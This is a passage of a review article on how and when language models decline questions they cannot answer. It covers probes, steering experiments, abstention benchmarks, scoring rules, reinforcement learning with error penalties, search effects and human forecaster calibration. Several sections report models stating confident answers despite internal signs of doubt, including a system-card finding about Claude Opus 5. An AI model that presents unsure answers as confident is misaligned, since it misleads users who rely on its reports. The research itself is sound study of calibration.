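This account also explains one kind of confabulation. The suppression $k$ depends largely on whether the name is familiar, but answering the question requires a particular fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the features for known people and known answers were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Reducing their activity enough made the model decline to answer. For a less well-known researcher, these features were inactive and the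 model declined without any intervention.

### Recognition without facts

A model can recognise a name but recall very few facts about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A linear probe at the end of the question separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. But under a strict rule requiring five correct answers out of five, the models answered correctly about very few of the 42 famous athletes.

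| Model size (parameters) | Athletes correct, strict marking | Athletes correct, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The strict rule also penalised answers that were cut off at the length limit, so the lenient column is a fairer measure of knowledge. Under either rule, the smallest model recognised athletes about whom it gave almost no reliable information. A typical wrong answer correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won.

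Failing to recognize a name also did not lead the models to decline to answer. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the four models declined only twice. In the formula, $b$ was so low that even an invented name did not raise the total above zero.

A follow-up by Brzezinka (2026), *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, compared refusals in four models from different families, again using Polish questions. Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B never declined in 1,600 answers each. Gemma 4 12B declined 44% of questions about real names and 62% of questions about invented ones. But it declined over half of the questions about real people and only 3% of those about real cities, so its threshold for declining seems to depend on the subject as well as on familiarity. Probes could tell real names from invented ones in all four models (AUROC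 0.86 to 0.93), so the other three encoded this difference but didn't use it to decline.

Brzezinka then pushed Gemma's activations along the difference between their average for famous athletes and their average for obscure and invented ones. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random pushes of the same size produced no refusals and often garbled the text. The direction can therefore control whether the model declines, but the experiment doesn't quite show that the model normally uses it that way, because Brzezinka applied the push to every token, including those of the answer.

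### Confidence and a threshold

A model might answer a question because a name in it is familiar or because it has high confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence in four phases. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, and made them multiple choice by having another model write three wrong options for each. The options for a question were not always of the same kind. For example, one question asked who received an engineering award in 2010, and its options were three people and "Golden Gate".

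| Phase | What the model had to do | What the phase tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four options | Confidence when declining is impossible |
| 2 | Choose one of the four or decline | Whether phase 1 confidence predicts declining |
| 3 | The same, with steering | Whether changing confidence changes declining |
| 4 | Decline if confidence is below a stated threshold | Whether the model applies the threshold |

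Confidence here means the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. In phase 2, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. The researchers modelled this as

$$P(\text{decline}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

where $C$ is the confidence from phase 1 and $D$ measures how easy the question is. The fitted threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline. It was about 77% for GPT-4o and 38% for Gemma 3 27B. These numbers depend on what else is in the model. With confidence as the only predictor, GPT-4o's coefficients were $\beta_0 = 2.746$ and $\beta_C = -4.871$, which put the threshold at 2.746/4.871, or about 56%.

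The evidence that confidence affected whether the model declined to answer is clearer than the evidence for where the threshold was. The effect of confidence was about ten times larger than that of difficulty, the question's wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered GPT-4o's probability of declining by about 12 points.

But every question had a correct option, even though the phase 2 prompt warned that some might not and told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o's refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how often it declines in normal use. GPT-4o was also poor at choosing which questions to decline. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If it had answered the declined questions as it did in phase 1, about 60% of those answers would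 have been right.

In phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. The model declined to answer 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The pushes were at most 6% of the activation's length, far smaller than those in the experiments on names, so the results are strong evidence that the direction affects whether the model declines.

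It is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the difference in probability between the best answer and declining, so the direction could partly represent a readiness to decline. In a further analysis, they attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to declining. But the model declines when declining is the most probable option, so the 67% figure partly restates the steering effect.

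In phase 4, most of the models gave the instructed threshold a different weight from their own confidence. A model that followed the rule exactly would treat one extra point of confidence as offsetting one extra point of threshold, a ratio of 1. The measured ratios were 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 for Gemma. GPT-4o was also too cautious overall. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Under the original instructions, Gemma hardly declined until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

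### A second kind of confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its phase 1 answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This verbal confidence was worse than the answer's probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4). Each measure still predicted whether a model would decline after the researchers accounted for the other, in all four models and in both phase 2 and phase 4. A model's decision to decline therefore depends partly on the probability of its answer and partly on less accurate signals.

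Gemma's answer probability and verbal confidence both seem to come from its activations just before the answer. A linear probe on those activations explained 58% of the variation in answer probability and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. Given the activations, neither measure added much to predictions of the other. The activations were poor at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. The information they did contain about correctness did not help predict when Gemma would decline to answer, beyond what the two confidence measures already predicted. Gemma declined based on its confidence, which only weakly predicted whether it was right on these questions.

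### Ignorance or the training cutoff?

A researcher who wants free-form questions that a model can't answer might ask about events after its training data ends. But such questions usually mention a recent year, so a model could learn to decline them based on the year alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore adds obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The answers were probably in the training data, but a small model is unlikely to have learned them.

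The table shows how Qwen3 1.7B responded to the three kinds of question.

| Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model answered every obscure question and got two thirds of them wrong. It declined only questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, typically beginning its reply with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Without the obscure questions, the test would have greatly overstated the model's ability to recognise what it does not know.

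The model also gave 246 wrong answers about later events, so the date was not the only factor. Kazei trained probes on the activation just before the answer to predict whether the model would decline or confabulate. For Qwen, the probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the question, and 9.6 points more accurate on questions about later events. The gain was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise.

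Predicting whether an answer would be right was harder. The probes gained little over the question-only classifiers, and on the obscure questions Qwen's probe did 2.5 points worse. But on two standard sets of trivia questions, Llama's probe gained 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen's. Most of Llama's gain remained when Kazei left out the questions Llama declined. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because a Qwen model larger than Llama gained only 6 points on the first set. The difference may come from post-training, since Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the Qwen report describes no such step.

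### Refusals that turn into answers

Kazei also steered Qwen along the refusal direction, with a single push at the last token of the question. The table shows the effect on 30 questions the model originally answered wrong and 30 it answered right. Push sizes are relative to the length of a typical activation.

| Original answer | Result | No push | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
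| Wrong | Actually declines | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Right | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Right | Still answers correctly | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

With a strong enough push, the model almost always began as if to decline. But a reply that starts with "As of 2024" can easily continue with an answer, and about two thirds of the replies to questions the model had originally answered wrong did. Forcing the model to begin with the opening word, without changing any activations, also produced real refusals about a third of the time. The push at this late layer seems to have determined only the first word, with the rest coming from ordinary text prediction.

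Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of the right answers stayed right. Suppressing refusals did not uncover hidden knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, a very large push produced real refusals on 87% of the questions the model had answered incorrectly, but pushes no larger than a typical activation produced them on only 30% to 40%.

### Problems that cannot be solved

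Reasoning models often fail to say that a question has no answer, even though they have more opportunity than other models to notice. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems that researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. One problem was to find the value of an expression containing an operation that was never defined. The prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. Otherwise they invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

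Liu and colleagues trained probes on models' activations during reasoning to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most models. They also interrupted failed attempts and asked the model for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that would have reached the length limit, the model could answer "I don't know" at some point. For many of the failures, it could also correctly explain what was wrong with the problem.

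The title's claim that the models "err knowingly" is stronger than this evidence supports. The model was asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, which gave it the conclusion. The probe read activations from reasoning that sometimes stated that information was missing, so a classifier of the text might have done as well. But even if the sign of missing information was visible in the text, the model had produced that text and then failed to act on it.

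Researchers can also reduce these failures without teaching the model anything new about the problems. Liu and colleagues monitored the model's activations for signs that a problem was unsolvable, and intervened during its reasoning to make it more likely to decline. This raised correct refusals from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than two percentage points in both.

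### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In all of these studies, a model's decision to decline does not always match its internal signals. The failure is in the second step of abstention, acting on the signal. Bielik distinguishes real names from invented ones but still answers questions about the invented ones. Gemma 4 declines far more readily for people than for cities, and the reasoning models can identify a flaw in a problem and still produce a solution.

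The clearest conflict is over whether models decline or answer by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining is the default and recognition suppresses it. Kazei concludes that Qwen3 1.7B answers by default and that a recent date is the main trigger for declining, partly because a sparse autoencoder contained features for refusal but none for confabulation. That is weak evidence, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations. It is more convincing that the model refused none of 153 obscure questions.

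Both accounts could be right about their own models. In the formula, $b$ would be positive in Haiku and negative in Qwen. Llama 3.2 3B looks more like Haiku, since it declined 97.5% of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, which fits the fact that Haiku guessed about Batkin when it was not in the assistant's role. A proper test would give the same base model two kinds of post-training, which none of these studies did. Ferrando and colleagues' results fit either default, because removing the "unknown" direction would reduce refusals whether that feature was on by default until something suppressed it or off by default until an unfamiliar name triggered it.

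The steering results also seem to conflict on how much steering can change a model's response. Steering Gemma 4 along the familiarity direction in the middle layers produced complete refusals, whereas Qwen often went back to answering after it was steered in the late layers. The middle layers may affect whether the model answers, while the late layers affect how its response begins. Consistent with this, steering Gemma 4 along a separate refusal direction in a late layer had a weaker effect, and none on questions about famous athletes. But Brzezinka steered throughout the answer and Kazei steered only once, which could equally explain why the two models' results differ.

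The studies also differ on whether the model evaluates its familiarity with the subject or its confidence in an answer. The work on names suggests familiarity, which is available before any answer. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, activations held almost no information about confidence until the model had read the answer options, which followed the question. This may be because nearly all SimpleQA questions are obscure, so familiarity varies little between them. Questions about minor details of famous people's lives would separate the two accounts, because a model that relies on familiarity should confabulate, while one that relies on confidence in its answer should decline.

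## How often do models decline questions they cannot answer?

How often models decline depends heavily on how the test scores their answers. On most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, because a guess might be right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains invented facts.

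### When does answering pay?

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, $t$, to the instructions, with the familiar penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, 1 point for a right one and 0 for declining. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

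At $t$ = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula and would lower the break-even point to two thirds.) If a well-calibrated model has a confidence of 0.6, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should decline. If its confidence is 0.8, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. Ordinary grading is the case $t$ = 0, where the model should answer even with a confidence of 0.01.

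OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. But if a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point and declining earns 0, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. If an error loses 3 points instead, the scores are −201 and −56. Declining every question would score 0, which is better than both models under either penalty.

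Kalai and colleagues want the target stated in the question because the best level of caution depends on the penalty, and a model can't reliably match its caution to a penalty it isn't given. But stating the target helps only if the model applies it, and the small models that Moon tested mostly did not.

Their paper also explains why a base model can't avoid errors just by learning more text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data leave out. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate on these facts must be at least roughly this share, provided the model meets a weak form of calibration. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Other kinds of systems can avoid errors entirely.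 For example, a database of known answers could return "I don't know" for everything else, though it would decline a great many questions.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Raising the confidence threshold for answering usually makes a model's remaining answers more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of questions it answers. A fair comparison between two models therefore has to hold either accuracy or coverage fixed. Using the same confidence threshold for both models fixes neither, because an overconfident model will answer far more questions at that threshold.

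*Jev in Medicine* compares GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to a list of options. On 1,373 medical exam questions, Jev was better calibrated (ECE 0.063 against 0.146), and its probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably (AUROC 0.845 against 0.801). With a cut-off of 0.9, Jev would answer 53% of the questions and GPT-6 Sol 93%. The table gives scores for these answers under three penalties for an error, corresponding to $t$ = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The last row uses a higher cut-off for GPT-6 Sol, so that it also answers 53% of the questions.

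| System | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, cut-off 0.9 | 678 | 48 | 630 | 534 | 246 |
| GPT-6 Sol, cut-off 0.9 | 1,100 | 180 | 920 | 560 | −520 |
| GPT-6 Sol, higher cut-off | 683 | 42 | 641 | 557 | 305 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is small, GPT-6 Sol should answer nearly every question. When the penalty is large, the 0.9 confidence cut-off works very badly for GPT-6 Sol because its answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are correct less than 90% of the time. Raising the cut-off fixes this, and GPT-6 Sol then does slightly better than Jev when both answer the same share of questions. Jev's better calibration and ranking did not make up for its lower accuracy over all the questions (74.8% against 82.7%), which left it with more errors to filter out.

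### Questions that nobody could answer

SimpleQA questions all have answers, but AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, includes more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, to which a model should not give a definite answer. Each falls into one of six groups: it has no agreed answer, has a false premise, concerns events after the model's training, is a matter of opinion, comes with text that omits a key detail, or leaves unclear what the user wants. The researchers made some of the maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question, which might leave only "How many apples are left?"

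The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. A model could reach 100% by declining everything, so the researchers also checked precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It counted caveats and requests for clarification as abstention, not only statements like "I don't know."

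Recall ranged from almost perfect on a small set of well-known mysteries to almost zero on medical cases with missing information. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but neither led on every dataset. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Models that answered more questions correctly weren't reliably better at abstaining. They tended to abstain better on maths problems with missing details, but worse on questions about recent events.

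Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary assistants they were built from. Abstention recall fell by 24% on average, even on maths and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing details. Letting s1.1 reason for longer increased its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of incomplete maths problems and got worse on another. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, as models also did on the unsolvable maths problems that Liu and colleagues studied.

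The incentive argument could explain this, since reasoning training typically rewards a correct final answer, and declining never earns that reward. Tülu 3 is an open model with a released version from each stage of post-training, so abstention can be compared across stages. The early stages, which use example responses and human preferences, improved abstention in most of the six groups, though not when key details were missing. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced it. This fits the explanation, but the evidence comes from one family of models. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

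Part of the problem is that the models had not been told they could decline. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little loss of precision. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the recall figures are weak evidence about current models. The comparisons before and after reasoning training are more likely to hold for newer models.

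### Why a low hallucination rate can be misleading

For current models, the most useful regular measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems. In its benchmark, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, models answer 6,000 difficult factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities without search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and says that declining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into right ($c$), partly right ($p$), wrong ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). The main score is

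$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

An error costs as much as a right answer earns, so this is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with $t$ = 0.5. However, the prompt doesn't state the penalty. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The denominator excludes questions the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one. Someone reading the answers needs a different number, the share of given answers that are wrong, which is $i/(c+i)$ if partly right answers are excluded. The table shows both, calculated from published results with rounding.

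| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share of answers that are wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Omniscience 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, Omniscience 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | 57% |

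Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, yet more than half its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has more than twice that rate, but only about one in eight of its answers is wrong. If Fable declined 19 of every 100 questions, all of them ones it now gets right, its rate would fall from 57% to 30%, even though it would give fewer correct answers and make just as many errors.

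In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led the ranking with an index of only 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all models except Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, respectively. A model that always declined would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36, which shows how freely these models guessed. It also shows a weakness of the index, which can rank a model highly even if it never answers a question.

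Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, and it now calls the index the Net Score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest reasoning setting, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which means it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next with 8%. A model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it probably gets its low rate by declining most of the questions.

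The Fable results are labelled "default fallback". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that, for the earlier Fable 5, another Claude model answers when safety rules stop Fable from responding, and Artificial Analysis includes those answers. The score may therefore reflect more than one model. A tenth of the questions are public, but memorisation doesn't seem to be a problem, since 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions.

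### What the developers' own tests report

System cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model, also report these trade-offs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult factual questions. The model got 60.1% right and 27.0% wrong, and was unsure about the other 12.9%. It answered many more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6, which got 41% right, but when it didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time.

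In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as in the earlier card, then slightly less than half of the additional answers were right, and a penalty of more than 1 point per error would make the drop in score larger.

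A July 2026 card from Anthropic reports that testers found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. This is a different failure, because the model apparently had some sign of doubt but did not act on it.

### Exam questions with no right option

In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested models' metacognition, or awareness of their own knowledge and its limits. They built a multiple-choice test, MetaMedQA, from US medical licensing questions. Every question has four medical options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". "None of the above" is correct for 115 questions, and "I don't know or cannot answer" is correct for another 162, including malformed questions and 100 about the Glianorex, a fictional organ.

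Griot and colleagues tested 12 models on medical questions and found that all of them were poor at recognising what they could not answer. The models often chose an option confidently when the correct one was absent. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with two later OpenAI models, and *Jev in Medicine* added GPT-6 Sol.

| Model | All questions right | "None of the above" recognised | "I don't know" recognised | ECE | AUROC |
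|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.4% | 19.1% | 25.9% | 0.276 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.062 | 0.819 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 73.9% | 8.6% | 0.146 | 0.801 |

More capable models were clearly better at recognising when the correct answer was missing, which makes sense because a model that knows the right diagnosis can see that it is not on the list. Recognising an unanswerable question is a separate skill. GPT-6 Sol was far worse at this than even GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that got almost half of the questions wrong.

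Different instructions may explain much of this gap. In the reanalysis, the two older models were asked to state for every question whether they needed more information, which hinted that some questions might be incomplete. GPT-6 Sol received no such hint, and a direct warning had made a very large difference to GPT-4o. These numbers therefore don't show that GPT-6 Sol is worse than GPT-5.5 at recognising unanswerable questions.

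The fictional organ is also a debatable test. *Could you be wrong* (2025) gave ChatGPT a question about the Glianorex and got a medical answer. When asked "could you be wrong", the model pointed out that the organ was fictional and described the real medicine on which it had based its answer by analogy. The paper argues that choosing a medical option therefore doesn't prove a lack of metacognition. The objection is fair, since a sensible exam candidate might also play along, but a user who didn't ask the follow-up question would have seen only the confident answer. The organ can't fully explain GPT-6 Sol's result either, because the model chose "I don't know" for only 14 of the 162 questions, although 62 had nothing to do with the Glianorex.

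MetaMedQA also doesn't reward a model for choosing "I don't know" when a question is merely too hard for it. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, scores MetaMedQA by plain accuracy, so "I don't know" earns a point on an unanswerable question and nothing on an answerable one, however obscure. To get the highest expected score, a model should choose "I don't know" only when that option is the most likely to be marked correct, and should otherwise guess. The test measures whether models detect faulty questions, and is much less informative about whether they decline answerable questions that are too hard for them.

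### Can training teach a model to decline?

If scoring encourages guessing, training with a penalty for errors should discourage it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* with Qwen3-14B, an open model, on short factual questions from TriviaQA. Each prompt included a confidence threshold, $\tau$. A right answer earned $1-\tau$ points, an error lost $\tau$ and declining earned nothing. These scores equal the ones Kalai and colleagues proposed, multiplied by $1-\tau$, so the best strategy is the same.

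In an earlier round of experiments, they trained one version of the model with such a penalty and another with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The first version scored 17 more points per 100 questions on TriviaQA and 31 more on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Both versions were scored with the penalty, so this advantage is expected, but it confirms that the reward affects how much a model guesses.

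In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues tested whether training the model with reinforcement learning is better than leaving it alone and filtering its answers. They tried two filters. The simple one uses P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when shown its own answer. They calibrated this probability on 500 questions and showed an answer only if the calibrated probability exceeded $\tau$. The other filter, a learned selector, is a copy of the model with some additional weights, trained on 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer is right. They calibrated its predictions the same way.

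The table gives average results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the researchers had not used in the reinforcement learning. They tried four versions of reinforcement learning, and the table shows the one with the highest score. Scores are points per 100 questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Answers wrong | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
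| Original model, told the threshold | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Simple confidence filter | 2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

Reinforcement learning made the model decline much more often. But training took about 24 hours across all runs, and the trained model still scored below the simple filter, which required no training of the model. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions the trained model answered by only about two percentage points.

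One likely obstacle is that, in this kind of training, the model writes eight responses to a question and learns from how their rewards differ. If the model answers all eight times, a higher $\tau$ lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves the differences unchanged. The model can learn that errors now carry a larger penalty only when it answers in some of the eight attempts and declines in others. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains their results. Differences between training runs were also too large to say which of the four versions was best.

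The learned selector beat the simple filter on TriviaQA in all three training runs. Its scores separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.779 for the filter. Calibrating the simple filter on the same 8,000 marked answers didn't help, because rescaling its scores adds no information.

At a threshold of 0.85, the simple filter showed only two answers to 2,000 questions. It made no errors but was almost useless. Even the selector withheld many correct answers. At least 45 of every 100 answers the model wrote for TriviaQA were right, and the selector showed about 26 of them. This much caution is justified under the scoring rule if errors are as harmful as the thresholds imply, but it would be a nuisance to someone who can easily check an answer.

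On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than declining everything. The selector still ranked answers better than the simple filter, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But both filters had been calibrated on TriviaQA, and 43% of the answers the selector showed were wrong, although even the lower threshold was meant to allow at most 35%. Strict grading partly explains these results. A human check of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the automatic marking had counted as errors. With those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to about −0.4, and its interval included zero. So on new questions the selector may do about as well as declining everything, but there is no evidence that it does better.

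### Search makes declining harder

Search tools can help a model answer questions it couldn't answer alone, which is better than declining, but they can't supply an answer where none exists. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half answerable and half unanswerable, with the two halves closely matched in topic and length. For example, they counted "What is the capital of Georgia?" as unanswerable because Georgia could be the country or the US state, while the same question about "the country of Georgia" has a clear answer.

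With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's figures of 24.0% and 12.8% are these changes relative to the starting values. Models did worst on questions with missing details, declining only 27.7% of them without search and 22.0% with it.

Most of the average drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which declined 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models dropped by about 2.5 percentage points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, declined slightly more often with search. Almost every model gained a lot from search on answerable questions, so search is still worthwhile in most uses.

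Models were also considerably more likely to decline when the search results included a document indicating that the question had no answer or rested on a mistake. Such documents are rare, since people seldom write pages explaining, for example, that tigers don't lay eggs. A search for a nonexistent fact usually returns pages about something similar, which the model can mistake for evidence, so more searching makes it less likely to decline. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, it declined fewer and fewer of the unanswerable questions, while its accuracy on answerable ones stopped improving after about seven searches.

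## How well do human experts judge the limits of their knowledge?

Like language models, people need some sense of how likely their answer is to be right, and have to act on it, before they say "I don't know". Psychologists have studied both steps for decades, but mostly in students answering general-knowledge questions. Fewer studies have tested experts, and their results differ widely between professions.

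### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has given the public numerical probabilities of rain across the country since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that forecasters could produce well-calibrated probabilities ("reliable" ones, in meteorologists' terms) for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures.

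Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Meteorologists split the Brier score into three parts to show why:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b - a_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b - \bar a)^2 \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a)$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $n_b$ is the number that state the probability $c_b$, $a_b$ is the fraction of those $n_b$ forecasts for which the event happens, and $\bar a$ is the fraction for all $N$. The first term is calibration error. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate more likely cases from less likely ones. The third depends only on how common the event is.

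Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. A forecaster who says 30% every day has perfect calibration, no resolution and a Brier score of 0.21. Another says 60% on 40 days, 24 of them wet, and 10% on the other 60, six of them wet. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a resolution of 0.06 and a better Brier score of 0.15. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that US rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated and unbiased but somewhat lacking in resolution and discrimination. Forecasters see computer-generated forecasts before they give their own, so their good calibration doesn't come from human judgment alone.

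### Physicians

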